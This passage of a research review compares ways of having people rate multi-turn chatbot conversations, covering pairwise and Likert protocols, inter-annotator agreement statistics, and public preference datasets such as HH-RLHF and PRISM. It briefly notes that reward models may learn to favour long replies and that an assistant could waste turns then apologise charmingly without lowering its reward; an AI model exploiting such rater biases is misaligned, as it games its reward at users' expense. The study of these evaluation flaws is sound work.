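All the pairwise protocols did well in the length comparison, probably because a longer reply stands out next to a shorter one. Workers in the per-turn protocol also had to explain their choices. Those who picked the full model used words such as "information" and "detailed", while those who picked the variant wrote "simple", "short" and "direct". If side-by-side comparison makes length more noticeable, a reward model trained on such comparisons may learn to favour long replies, whether or not users need them.

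The two model sizes were hard to tell apart with any protocol. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* had already found no significant difference between them on self-chats. Rating whole dialogues worked slightly better than rating turns, perhaps because small differences become visible only when they add up over a conversation. Judging by turn also let a minor difference in style affect the results. The large model won only 26% of preference choices on its first reply, apparently because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" less often than the small one.

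Fine-tuning made the biggest difference to whether a reply fitted what the user had just said. A worker in the middle of a chat notices at once when the chatbot ignores their question, and can compare that reply with a better one beside it, but someone reading two finished chats between strangers can miss the problem. The workers' reasons support this explanation, since they often used words such as "follows", "responds" and "contradicts" when they chose the fine-tuned model.

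The gap between 93% and 70% on preference comes partly from how the votes were counted. Workers preferred the fine-tuned model's replies on 80% of all turns, and on 82% of turns after the first. Taking the majority within each conversation raised the figure to 93%. Some of that rise is automatic, since a model with an independent 82% chance of winning each of five turns would win the majority 96% of the time. But even without taking majorities, the 80% from single turns is well above the 70% from whole dialogues, and on humanness the corresponding figures were 81% and 54%.

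The majority vote also made the results less repeatable. Smith and colleagues split the ratings into blocks of 45 minutes of work and measured how much the win rate varied between blocks. In the size comparison, the standard deviation was 24 percentage points with the majority vote and 8 without it.

The two pairwise protocols also measure partly different things. In the per-turn version, both models answer the same history, which contains replies from each of them. This isolates the next reply, but neither model has a conversation of its own, so a habit such as returning to the same topic may never appear. The per-dialogue version can reveal each model's habits, but it compares conversations with different people about different things. Mixing the two, with five self-chat judgements for every turn judgement, gave the full model 80% in the length comparison and 69% in the fine-tuning comparison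 on preference. The mixture avoided the worst results but did not match the best protocol in every case.

### Which turns shape the final rating

The single-model protocols used the same chats, so Smith and colleagues could fit a linear regression that predicted a worker's final rating from that worker's marks for the replies at each of the six turns. Later turns generally had larger coefficients, meaning that a good reply near the end was more strongly associated with a higher final rating than a good reply near the start.

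Psychologists have described two effects that could distort such a rating. The primacy effect gives early impressions more weight in the overall judgement. The recency effect gives the latest information more weight, especially when people judge straight away. The workers rated each chat as soon as it ended, so one would expect a recency effect.

The regression doesn't prove this bias, however. The first replies were mostly greetings, which reveal little about a chatbot, so a worker would be right to give them less weight. Later replies may also deserve more weight because they show whether the chatbot remembers what came before. Separating bias from good judgement would require moving the same bad reply from the end of a chat to its beginning and checking whether the rating changed. Smith and colleagues' chats also had only six turns, so they are weak evidence of what a rater remembers from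 turn 3 of a 40-turn conversation.

A recency effect could be harmless or harmful in training. In the cover-letter case, the letter comes at the end and deserves most of the weight. But if an assistant wastes ten turns and then apologises charmingly, the effect would keep the wasted turns from lowering the reward.

### Four methods on longer conversations

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022; revised 2023) used longer chats and more detailed questions. Forty-six undergraduates held 400 conversations, 100 with each of four chatbots. The conversations averaged 30.3 messages, or about 15 turns as this report counts them (the paper calls each message a turn). Experienced annotators from the company Surge AI then rated the transcripts with four methods.

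In dialogue Likert, a rater scores the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as consistency, relevance, emotional understanding and overall quality. Turn Likert uses the same scale and qualities for each chatbot reply. In pairwise comparison, the rater reads two conversations and picks the better one on each quality, or "neither". In the fourth method, which the researchers designed, the rater answers yes-or-no questions about each reply for 16 behaviour labels, including whether the reply contradicts something the chatbot said earlier, ignores the user or gets a fact wrong.

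A second annotator rated 100 of the conversations to measure agreement. To test sensitivity, the researchers counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots differed significantly on each rating at the 5% level, using 32 conversations per chatbot or 32 conversation pairs. To test coverage, they measured how well each method's ratings together predicted the overall quality rating from the student who held the conversation.

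| Method | Agreement between raters | Chatbot pairs told apart, average per label | Same, for overall quality | Coverage | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue Likert | Below most behaviour labels | 2.3 of 6 | 1 | Lower, with much overlap between ratings | 2.8 |
| Turn Likert | Similar to dialogue Likert | 3.3 of 6 | 4 | Lower, with less overlap | 19.9 |
| Pairwise comparison | Similar, but higher than dialogue Likert for overall quality | 0.8 of 6 | 1 | Lower, with much overlap | 4.4 |
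| Behaviour labels | Highest for most labels | 3.3 of 6 | – | Highest | 15.2 |

The behaviour labels did best overall, but probably not just because they apply to single replies. Turn Likert ratings do too, and annotators agreed on them no more than on dialogue Likert ratings. For behaviour labels, annotators answer concrete questions such as "Does this reply contradict an earlier one?", which depend less on personal judgement than "how consistent is this reply, from 1 to 5?" Annotators also had to practise on three conversations with known answers for each behaviour task, and those who made too many mistakes on the last one could not continue. The paper describes this training only for the behaviour labels, so some of their advantage may come from better-prepared raters.

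Agreement also depended on how many labels annotators had to track at once. In an early pilot with four to nine labels, agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers split the work into tasks with at most four labels, agreement among graduate students rose from 0.39 to 0.50. In *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) also warn that every extra quality annotators rate adds cost and mental load.

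A rater who likes a conversation tends to score it highly on every dialogue-level scale, so eight scores contain little more information than one. This overlap makes it harder to tell why a conversation failed, but it matters less when training needs only one number. Finch and colleagues conclude that dialogue Likert ratings may be the most cost-effective and robust way to measure overall quality, and they recommend behaviour labels for finding specific weaknesses.

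### What each kind of label costs

Turn Likert took seven times as long as dialogue Likert, with a median of 19.9 minutes per conversation against 2.8. This is because annotators rated each of the eight qualities in a separate task, so they read every conversation eight times. Each quality took about two and a half minutes. A developer who wants a single overall score for every reply would therefore need about as much annotation time as Finch and colleagues needed for eight scores of the whole conversation.

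The 15.2 minutes for behaviour labels covers the final selection of labels, while all 16 took 25.6 minutes. The 4.4 minutes for pairwise comparison seems to be the time per pair of conversations, because the paper's estimate of $290 to compare all 400 conversations, at $20 an hour, fits 200 comparisons of that length. For the same 400 conversations and hourly rate, the estimates are $374 for dialogue Likert, $2,658 for turn Likert and $2,023 for the final behaviour labels.

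Smith and colleagues report the total working time for each method. For each pair of models and each question, pairwise per-turn ratings took 5.73 hours and produced an average of 231 choices between replies, while pairwise per-dialogue ratings took 6.03 hours and produced an average of 324 choices between dialogues. Single-model chats took 4.39 hours per model and produced turn and dialogue ratings on all three questions. At those rates, comparing two models on all three questions takes about 17 hours with pairwise per-turn ratings, 18 hours with pairwise per-dialogue ratings and 9 hours with single-model chats.

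Raters can also reuse finished conversations in different comparisons. Ten conversations from each of two models make 100 possible pairs. The benefit is limited because all 100 judgements would depend on the same ten conversations per model, which may not be typical.

### Where the two studies clash

The studies disagree most obviously about how well comparing whole dialogues works. Li and colleagues presented it as more sensitive than a rating scale, and Smith and colleagues found it among the best protocols in the length comparison. But in Finch and colleagues' study, it was the least sensitive of the four methods and could not distinguish any pair of chatbots on three of the eight qualities.

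Sample size accounts for much of this. With 32 choices and no ties, a model has to win 23, or 72%, for a two-sided sign test to reach the 5% level. With 324 choices, about 56% is enough. Of Smith and colleagues' nine results for whole dialogues between a person and a chatbot, only the three for length were above 72%, so the other six would have counted as no difference with Finch and colleagues' sample.

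The number of conversations can't be the whole explanation, because dialogue Likert had the same number per chatbot and still did better. Ratings may preserve information that is lost in a choice, since a rater can give one conversation a 5 and the other a 2 instead of just preferring the first. Finch and colleagues also allowed "neither" as an answer, which the sign test normally ignores. Their raters had to keep about 60 messages in mind for each choice, compared with 24 in Smith and colleagues' study. Their chatbots also came from different projects with different strengths, so one might be more knowledgeable but less consistent than another, whereas Smith and colleagues changed one thing at a time.

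The earlier results were also less favourable to pairwise comparison than their summaries suggest. In Smith and colleagues' table, the 1-to-5 rating of a single dialogue beat the comparison of two human chats in all six rows for size and fine-tuning. In Li and colleagues' study, published rating-scale scores on engagingness showed significant differences for five of nine pairs of models. Pairwise comparison showed them for three pairs when it used human chats and for all nine when it used self-chats. Self-chats are cheap to collect, but they can mislead. One of the chatbots degenerated when talking to itself and came last, although it had done better with people.

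The two studies also disagree about ratings of turns. Smith and colleagues found marks for single replies less sensitive than the final rating in every row of their table, while Finch and colleagues found Likert ratings of turns more sensitive than Likert ratings of whole dialogues. Several differences in design could help explain this. Smith and colleagues' workers could only mark a reply as good or not, and they answered three questions at once during a six-turn chat. Finch and colleagues' annotators used a five-point scale and answered one question at a time, on conversations with about 15 replies each.

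The significance tests may also have exaggerated the sensitivity of turn ratings. Thirty-two conversations contain about 480 chatbot replies but produce only 32 dialogue ratings. Replies in the same conversation resemble each other, so the tests would have overstated the evidence from turn ratings if they treated each reply as independent.

Finch and colleagues left out the protocol that produced the 93%. Two replies can be compared fairly only if they follow the same history, and finished conversations with different chatbots have different histories. Finch and colleagues' results therefore don't contradict Smith and colleagues' finding that people spot an ill-fitting reply most easily when they are in the chat and can see an alternative.

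The choice of rater may matter as much as the unit being rated. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (2023), Liu, Lange and colleagues followed up the per-turn protocols with four chatbots based on GPT-2. Expert annotators judged replies from 60 conversations that other people had held, and their judgements agreed only moderately with the participants', at 0.44 to 0.51. The raters in Smith and colleagues' per-turn and single-model protocols were participants, while none of Finch and colleagues' annotators had taken part in the conversations they rated.

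Liu and colleagues estimated that to detect a 10-point gap in win rate, they needed 196 turns if workers had to pick one reply, and 667 if workers could accept both or neither. But they also found that forcing a choice can create differences, because it records a preference even when both replies are equally good. Position also had an effect, as workers selected the first of two replies 55% of the time and the second 49% (they could sometimes select both). When workers saw only one reply at a time, the smallest of the four models ranked highest, with 94% of its replies rated acceptable, although the side-by-side tests had ranked it below a larger model with the same training.

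### Evidence from current assistants

A limited search found no study that repeated either comparison with assistants from 2025 or 2026. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tests 25 recent models on conversations with users at risk of suicide or self-harm. Three clinicians rated the safety of 492 assistant replies on a three-point scale, and their agreement was about 0.03, almost the same as chance. When the same clinicians checked the final reply against specific criteria, such as whether it offered a suitable crisis service, their agreement was 0.64.

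The criteria also applied to single replies, so this doesn't compare turns with whole dialogues. The higher agreement may come from asking about something concrete, as the behaviour labels did. Part of the gap may come from the statistic, which can be close to zero when nearly every reply gets the same label. For example, the clinicians agreed 86% of the time on whether replies moralised, but the statistic was only 0.21.

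Rein and colleagues also tested whether labels change when they cover the whole conversation instead of just the last reply. A panel of language models checked 1,500 criteria both ways. For the whole conversation, most criteria counted as met if any reply met them. This changed 13.5% of the labels, nearly all of them from "not met" to "met". For example, an assistant that gives a crisis number early but not in its last reply would pass only when the whole conversation is graded. The clinicians' labels can't be used to decide which method is better, because the clinicians were instructed to grade the last reply.

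In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use satisfaction scores that 90 users gave to 6,474 assistant replies in their own conversations, on tasks such as planning a trip. To explain their design, more than to report a test of it, they argue that a few key turns can decide whether a user is satisfied, and that a score for the whole session dilutes those turns and cannot identify them.

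The rating times from 2022 are unlikely to apply to current assistants. The students in Finch and colleagues' study wrote about 11 tokens per message, and an annotator could read and rate a whole chat in under three minutes. In *DistressBench*, the median model's replies were about 320 words long. Fifteen such replies total 4,800 words, which would take about 20 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, not counting the time to answer the rating questions.

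## How consistently people judge long conversations

A reward model can learn a preference only if its raters at least partly share it. When two careful people score the same conversation differently, some of the training data reflects differences between the raters. Researchers measure consistency with inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which independent raters give the same label. They use several statistics for it, so an agreement of 0.70 can mean quite different things in two papers.

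### What the numbers mean

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it depends on how common each label is. Suppose two raters each call 70% of conversations "good". If they handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would say "good" 49% of the time and both would say "bad" 9% of the time, so they would agree on 58% of conversations by luck. If they actually agree on 80%, they have covered 22 of the 42 percentage points between luck and perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa is that fraction:

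kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can be low when nearly every item gets the same label, as with some of the clinicians' ratings in *DistressBench*. If both raters call 90% of conversations "good" and agree on 80%, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is −0.11.

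Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can take into account how far apart two ratings are. The version for numerical scales squares the difference between ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5.

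The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats each rating as the conversation's own quality plus noise, and gives the share of the variance that comes from quality. If quality contributes 0.3 of the variance and noise 0.7, the reliability of one rater is 0.3. Averaging five raters divides the noise by five, to 0.14, so the reliability of the average is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.14) = 0.68. For k raters with a single-rater reliability of r, the general rule, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, is

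reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The five raters agree with each other no more than before, yet a paper can correctly report either 0.3 or 0.68.

These statistics also depend on how much the conversations differ in quality. If the same raters, with the same noise, judged conversations with a third of the variance in quality, their single-rater reliability would drop from 0.3 to about 0.13.

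### Ratings of single replies

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a dataset from the freelancing platform Upwork. Professional writers composed hundreds of conversations about everyday tasks such as choosing a phone or planning a trip. The conversations averaged about 11 messages (Subasic and colleagues count each message as a turn). Raters saw a conversation up to some point, the writer's next message, and an alternative, usually from a language model. They scored whether the two messages had the same content and the same style, and whether the alternative was a reasonable way to continue.

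Five people rated each alternative, producing 30,715 sets of ratings. The average kappa was 0.33. With two equally common labels, that would mean two raters agreeing 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All five gave the same score on about 25% of items, but unanimity among five people is hard to reach. If each rater independently gave an item's most common score 76% of the time, all five would give it on only 25% of items.

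Among the alternatives, raters agreed most on random messages and close rephrasings of the writer's own, which the researchers had added as checks. So the raters were paying attention, and they agreed when the answer was obvious. During pilot studies, Subasic and colleagues also tried asking which of two replies was more reasonable, but gave this up because people struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another. This is a problem for preference pairs, since a good policy mostly produces pairs in which both replies are reasonable.

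*What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) found almost the same level of agreement in ConTurE, a set of 119 written conversations averaging about nine turns. Three crowdworkers rated each chatbot reply as disliked, somewhat liked or liked, and alpha was 0.31. The instructions asked them to consider both how relevant and how interesting a reply was, so two workers could agree that a reply was relevant but dull and still rate it differently.

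Both results can be explained without long conversations. In UPHELD, raters read a history that averaged 560 characters, or roughly 100 words.

### Ratings of whole conversations

*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that book flights, hotels and restaurants. Six people with graduate degrees in science or engineering rated 60 complete conversations with a simulated customer, 15 at each level of difficulty, from tasks involving one kind of service to tasks involving four. They used a scale from 1 to 5 with written descriptions of the scores. Alpha was 0.69 for coherence and 0.66 for helpfulness, about twice the figure for single replies in ConTurE.

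In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied harder conversations, in which simulated users described morally dubious behaviour, defended it, and became more hostile over time. Three trained annotators, all graduate-level researchers, rated 70 of these dialogues from 1 to 10 on four qualities. The ICC ranged from 0.68 for respectful tone to 0.72 for empathy, and was 0.70 overall.

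That 0.70 is the reliability of the three annotators' average, whereas the similar figure from *T1-BENCH* is for a single rater. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.44 for one of the three annotators, and about 0.87 for the average of three *T1-BENCH* raters judging coherence. These conversions are approximate because alpha and the ICC are not identical. The true gap between the two studies may be larger, because the ICC that Deng and colleagues chose ignores differences between strict and lenient raters, which alpha counts as disagreement.

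| Study | What people rated | Raters per item | Reported agreement | Approximate value for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subasic and colleagues | One reply | 5 | Kappa 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ghazarian and colleagues | One reply | 3 | Alpha 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Deng and colleagues | Whole conversation | 3 | ICC of the average, 0.68–0.72 | 0.41–0.46 |
| Winata and colleagues | Whole conversation | 6 | Alpha 0.66–0.69 | 0.66–0.69 |

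The studies in the table differed in too many ways to show that people agree more about whole conversations than about single replies. The people rating whole conversations were graduates with a detailed scoring guide, while those rating replies in ConTurE were crowdworkers with a sentence or two of advice. Booking a trip also has a fairly clear result, so raters can see whether the customer got the right hotel. The conversations in *T1-BENCH* came from assistants of very different ability. A language model acting as judge gave the weakest an average of 3.4 for helpfulness and the strongest almost 5. Raters agree more easily when a sample includes a few obvious failures.

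Some papers report no correction for chance. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked three annotators to score 100 conversations with a travel assistant on four qualities, from 1 to 5. On average, an annotator's score was 0.48 points from the median of the three. The annotators disagreed more than this average suggests, because the median is always one of the three scores, so one of the three distances is always zero. The other two add up to the gap between the highest and lowest scores. That gap therefore averaged 1.44 points, when the largest possible gap was 4.

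### Whether length itself lowers agreement

Longer conversations should be harder to judge consistently, and the most direct evidence for this comes from *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025). The paper tested a way to make a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, more empathetic by adjusting its internal activity. Three annotators answered ten questions about each of 200 items, 88 with a single reply and 112 from longer exchanges. Leaving out one question that worked badly throughout, kappa between the two main annotators averaged 0.76 on the single replies and 0.64 on the longer exchanges. Agreement was lower on the longer exchanges for all ten questions.

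The single replies and the longer exchanges also came from different experimental conditions, and the single replies varied much more in quality. Average overall scores ranged from 2.20 to 3.53 across the single-reply conditions but only from 3.08 to 3.44 across the longer-exchange conditions. As the earlier arithmetic showed, equally careful raters get a lower agreement score when the items are more alike. The longer exchanges also weren't very long. In each one, two language models added five messages to an opening from a real conversation, and only two of the five came from the model under test. If length caused the drop in agreement, it did so in conversations much shorter than 40 turns.

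In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) came closer to isolating length by keeping the replies the same and changing how much of the preceding conversation people saw. They took 40 dialogues in which one person recommended films to another, and chose one of the recommender's messages from each. Crowdworkers judged each message after seeing none, part or all of the earlier conversation. Some judged whether the film was relevant to the request. Others judged how useful the message was, and also saw what the film seeker wrote next.

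| Earlier conversation shown | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| None, but with the seeker's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| None, but with a summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| None, but with GPT-4's statement of what the seeker wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

People agreed more about relevance when they read more of the conversation. Those who hadn't seen the request couldn't judge whether a film suited it, and many gave the recommender the benefit of the doubt. Agreement about usefulness rose slightly when people read part of the conversation but fell when they read all of it. Siro and colleagues attribute the fall to conflicting evidence. For example, the recommender might repeat a film that had already come up, and the seeker might then agree to watch it. Someone who read only the end would call the message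 useful, while someone who read everything would have to decide whether the repetition mattered.

Memory is an unlikely explanation for that fall. The dialogues had 10 or 11 messages averaging 14 words each, or about 150 words in total, which is shorter than many single replies from a current assistant. The fall may be due to chance. With 40 items, 80% raw agreement and 50% agreement expected by chance, the standard error of kappa for one pair of raters is about 0.13. Averaging over three raters reduces this somewhat, but a difference of 0.12 is still weak evidence of a real fall.

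The effect on the labels was larger. Usefulness labels from people who saw no earlier messages matched labels from people who saw all of them only 15% of the time. Random choices from the three options would match about a third of the time, so the extra context seems to have moved the labels in a consistent direction. People who saw less gave more positive labels. A developer who saves money by showing raters only the last few messages could get labels that are reasonably consistent but too positive.

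Little evidence supports a general rule that people judge longer conversations less reliably. A proper test would lengthen a conversation without changing anything that matters to the verdict, for instance by adding a few irrelevant exchanges in the middle. Raters, assigned at random to the short or long version, would answer the same question about the same reply. Conversations with current assistants would also be a harder test than film recommendations because the replies are much longer.

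### Why raters disagree

Inattention is the first explanation to consider when raters disagree, and tired raters should become less consistent as a session goes on. Chebrolu and colleagues looked for this by calculating kappa over successive blocks of 50 items. Agreement did not decline over the 200 items, though it was erratic throughout on whether a reply contradicted itself. Their three annotators knew the project's scales well, so the result may not apply to crowdworkers paid by the item.

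In a second dataset, Ghazarian and colleagues compared the opinions of people who had talked aloud to an Alexa chatbot with those of annotators who read the transcripts. The annotators marked each reply as appropriate or not and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The average of their marks had a correlation of 0.50 with their own ratings of the conversation, but only 0.16 with the users' ratings. The researchers suggest that users, who couldn't look back at what was said, may have forgotten earlier parts of the conversation, and that annotators missed the tone of voice. The users' ratings were not simply random, since an automatic measure of how positive the users sounded had a correlation of 0.38 with them. Annotators can therefore be quite consistent with each other while missing much of what influenced users' ratings.

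A third cause is uncertainty about what the question refers to. Chebrolu and colleagues think agreement was lower on longer exchanges because it was unclear which turn a judgement should apply to. The largest drop in agreement, from 0.90 to 0.70, was for "Fulfills the user's request", which is consistent with this explanation because a longer exchange can contain several requests. In the cover-letter case, an assistant might ask a pointless question, then write an excellent letter. One rater judges the letter and gives a 5, while another averages over the conversation and gives a 3, though they would agree about each message.

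UPHELD has a similar problem within a single question. Its instructions allowed raters to call a reply unreasonable for being incoherent, rude, unhelpful or too wordy. In one example, a reply to someone shopping for a car asked at least six questions at once, and the rater marked it unreasonable. A rater who cared more about finding the right car might have accepted it.

Finally, people may understand a conversation in the same way but want different things from it, most clearly when safety is at issue. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid people to try to get harmful replies out of language models. When other workers reviewed some of the transcripts, they often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. With a handful of reviewers per transcript, it is hard to tell whether they disagree because some were careless or because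 they have different standards of harm.

Aroyo and colleagues (2023) designed the *DICES* dataset for this problem. More than 100 people in the United States rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and raters in the United States and India rated a further 990. The dataset records each rater's gender, age group and ethnicity, so researchers can check whether these groups judge conversations differently. Such differences would not show up among three like-minded raters. In Deng and colleagues' study, the annotators agreed as much on ethical guidance as on tone, but all three were graduate-level researchers, and a more varied group might have agreed less.

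Asking the same people to rate the same conversations again a few weeks later would help separate these causes. Raters who contradict their own earlier ratings were probably careless or unsure what the question meant. If raters repeat their own ratings but still disagree with each other, they more likely have stable differences in values or in how they read the question.

### What improves agreement

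Clearer questions reduce the uncertainty about what to judge. A question can name the turn it applies to, or state that the rating covers the whole conversation and how to weigh a bad start against a good finish. Breaking a broad judgement into concrete checks also helps, as the behaviour labels of Finch and colleagues and the clinicians' criteria in *DistressBench* suggest. But trying to improve agreement can narrow what the scores measure. Chebrolu and colleagues left three questions about factual plausibility out of their final scores because annotators systematically disagreed about them. The remaining scores were more reliable but no longer covered plausibility.

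Training seems to help people judge much more consistently. Before their main study, Chebrolu and colleagues had their annotators rate 75 practice items from negotiations and discuss the results. The reliability of the three-person average was 0.77 in practice, 0.88 on the empathy items and 0.91 on a later set of 200 negotiation items. For a single annotator, reliability rose from about 0.53 to 0.77 between the two sets of negotiations. Part of this increase may be conformity. In the practice round, two annotators compared their disagreements with the ratings of the third, who also rated the main items. Such training teaches people to apply one person's standard, which is useful if the standard is a written policy but harder to defend if the aim is to learn what users in general prefer.

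Summaries save reading time, but in the film study their effect on agreement was mixed. GPT-4's summaries led to less agreement about relevance than the full conversation did, and slightly more about usefulness. Workers complained that the summaries left out the seeker's emotions. Using the seeker's first request in place of a summary gave the highest agreement on both questions. This worked because these seekers rarely changed their minds, and it would fail if the user's aim shifted halfway through. Raters who all lack the same information can also agree on a wrong answer, and Siro and colleagues warn that the labels people agreed on after seeing only the first request may not have been the most accurate.

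The same caution applies to other help from models. A model could point raters to the turns where a user complained or an assistant contradicted itself, and let them judge the conversation themselves. Showing raters the model's own score is riskier. Siro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw a number before rating a dialogue gave ratings close to it. Agreement would go up, but only because raters had started from the same number, and it wouldn't show whether such scores are accurate for long conversations.

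Adding raters is the most predictable way to reduce random error. If a single rater's reliability is 0.3, three raters give 0.56, five give 0.68 and ten give 0.81. Each extra rater has to read the whole conversation, so the cost rises quickly when conversations are long. The money is probably well spent on a test set, where every label has to be trustworthy. For training data, a developer who can pay for five readings might do better to label five conversations once each, since random errors average out over the dataset and the reward model is trained on more varied conversations.

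Adding raters will not settle a disagreement about values. If 30% of people consistently object to a reply that the other 70% like, a larger panel only measures that split more precisely. A majority vote still records the reply as good, so a reward model trained on the majority labels gets no information about the objections. Keeping the individual ratings, as *DICES* does, preserves that information for methods that can use it.

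## What public multi-turn preference datasets contain

Consistent judgements of long conversations are expensive to collect, so many developers train reward models on data that others have released. Seven of the main public datasets contain multi-turn conversations with human preferences. In five of them, every preference compares replies at a single point in a conversation.

### What people compared

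The oldest of these datasets is HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), which Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. The first batch has the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons already mentioned and 42,000 from red-teaming, in which workers tried to get harmful replies out of the model. For the second batch, a reward model picked the best of several candidates, most often 16, before workers saw a reply. That batch has 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 from red-teaming. The third has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, with replies from RLHF-trained models that Anthropic updated about once a week.

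Developers were still using HH-RLHF data years later. For example, *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a training mix of eight datasets with about 796,000 samples, of which 115,396 are helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF.

The other releases differ mainly in who took part. Volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) and ranked each other's replies. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each participant's ratings to a survey of their background and values. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena chat with two anonymous models at once and vote for one. For HelpSteer3 (2025), Nvidia took user messages from existing chatbot logs and paid people to compare new replies. Meta's Community Alignment (2025) has comparisons by annotators in five countries. *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) contains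 conversations that mix text and images, with labels for single turns and for whole conversations.

| Dataset | Size | Typical number of turns | Who wrote the user messages | What people compared | When they gave the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 162,000 comparisons | About four comparisons per conversation | Paid crowdworkers | Two replies to the same history | During the chat, at each reply |
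| OpenAssistant | 161,443 messages in over 10,000 conversation trees | Varies by branch | Volunteers | Several replies to the same history | Once a message had several replies |
| Chatbot Arena, first release (2023) | 33,000 pairs of conversations | 1.2 on average | Visitors to the website | Two models' conversations with the same user messages | Whenever the user chose to vote |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | 3.4 on average | Paid participants | Up to four replies at first, then two | During the chat, at each reply |
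| HelpSteer3 | About 40,000 pairs | One or more | Users of other chatbots | Two replies to the same history | Later, from a transcript |
| Community Alignment | Almost 200,000 comparisons | Several | Mostly paid annotators | Four replies to the same history | During the chat, at each reply |
| InterMT | 32,459 preference annotations | Five or more in 42% of conversations | Language models | Replies, and whole conversations | Afterwards, first by turn and then overall |

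Only Chatbot Arena and InterMT let people compare conversations whose earlier replies differ. Conversations in the first Arena release average 1.2 turns, so at most about a fifth of them went beyond one exchange. Most votes in that release therefore also compare single replies.

### What a shared history leaves out

When both sides of a pair share a history, the training loss depends only on the gap between two scores:

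r(history, reply A) − r(history, reply B)

If we add to every score an amount g(history) that depends on the earlier conversation but not on the last reply, the loss stays the same, because the amount appears on both sides and cancels. Two reward models can therefore fit every label equally well and still rank two conversations with different histories in opposite orders.

For example, suppose one assistant asks ten pointless questions and then writes a good letter, while another writes the same letter after one useful question. A reward model could score the first conversation 3 points lower or 3 points higher without changing its loss. In practice, the model will generalise from what it has learned about last replies and may well penalise the ten questions, but training on these labels wouldn't correct it if it didn't.

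A reward model can learn from shared-history pairs that a reply should fit what the user said earlier. For example, if a user mentions in the second turn that they are vegetarian, and at the sixth turn one candidate reply suggests chicken and the other lentils, a rater can teach this by picking the lentils. If the conversation continues from the chicken instead, both candidates at the seventh turn follow the same mistake. The rater can reward a reply that corrects it, but the pair doesn't show how much worse the conversation already is than one without the mistake.

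This gap does little harm in ordinary RLHF, where the reward model compares replies to the same prompt. It matters when developers use the reward model to compare finished conversations that began with the same request and then diverged. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes HH-RLHF in a way that fits the first use: each sample is a prompt with a pair of responses, and the prompt is the whole earlier conversation.

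Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were somewhat more accurate on the first exchange and about equally accurate on all later ones. This suggests that a longer history didn't make the preferred reply much harder to predict. But each prediction still compared two replies to the same history, so the result doesn't test how well the models score whole conversations.

### Futures that nobody recorded

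HH-RLHF's helpfulness chats continue only from the preferred reply, so most of the possible conversations never take place. A chat with two replies to choose from at each of four points could go 16 ways, but it follows only one.

The loss is worst when workers' first impressions are wrong. In the cover-letter case, a developer might want the data to show that asking about the job leads to better letters, but each worker who rejected the question also removed the evidence that could have changed their mind. More data of the same kind would help only where some workers happen to choose the question.

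PRISM has a related problem, because it drops whole models after the first turn. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that participants wrote an opening message and rated replies from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with the underlying scores from 1 to 100 hidden. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two replies at each later turn. A model that gave a dull first reply but was good at remembering details would be dropped, and the participant would never see how it handled later turns.

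In red-teaming, HH-RLHF workers instead continued from the more harmful reply, to push the model as far as possible. Developers training for harmlessness treat the less harmful reply as the winner, so the history of a late red-teaming pair consists largely of replies that lost earlier comparisons. Training a reward model on such pairs gives it many examples of assistants that have already given in, and fewer of assistants that declined at the start and then kept talking to the user. Bai and colleagues think this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advise others to move conversations in the better direction.

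Conversation trees can record what happens after each of several replies to the same message. In OpenAssistant, however, different volunteers can write successive user messages in the same thread. One volunteer may ask for a letter, and another may have to make up a job when the assistant asks, "Which job is this for?" Nobody in such a thread can say whether the final letter met the original need.

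Transcripts can also lose the link between a reply and the user's reaction. Some companies' terms restrict the use of their models' output for training, so developers sometimes keep the user messages from old logs and have another model rewrite the assistant's side. Nvidia did this with multi-turn prompts in data it released in 2024. After such a rewrite, a user may complain about a mistake that is no longer in the transcript. The final pair of replies can still be labelled fairly, but the earlier turns are poor evidence of how people react to assistants.

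### Who takes part, and when they stop

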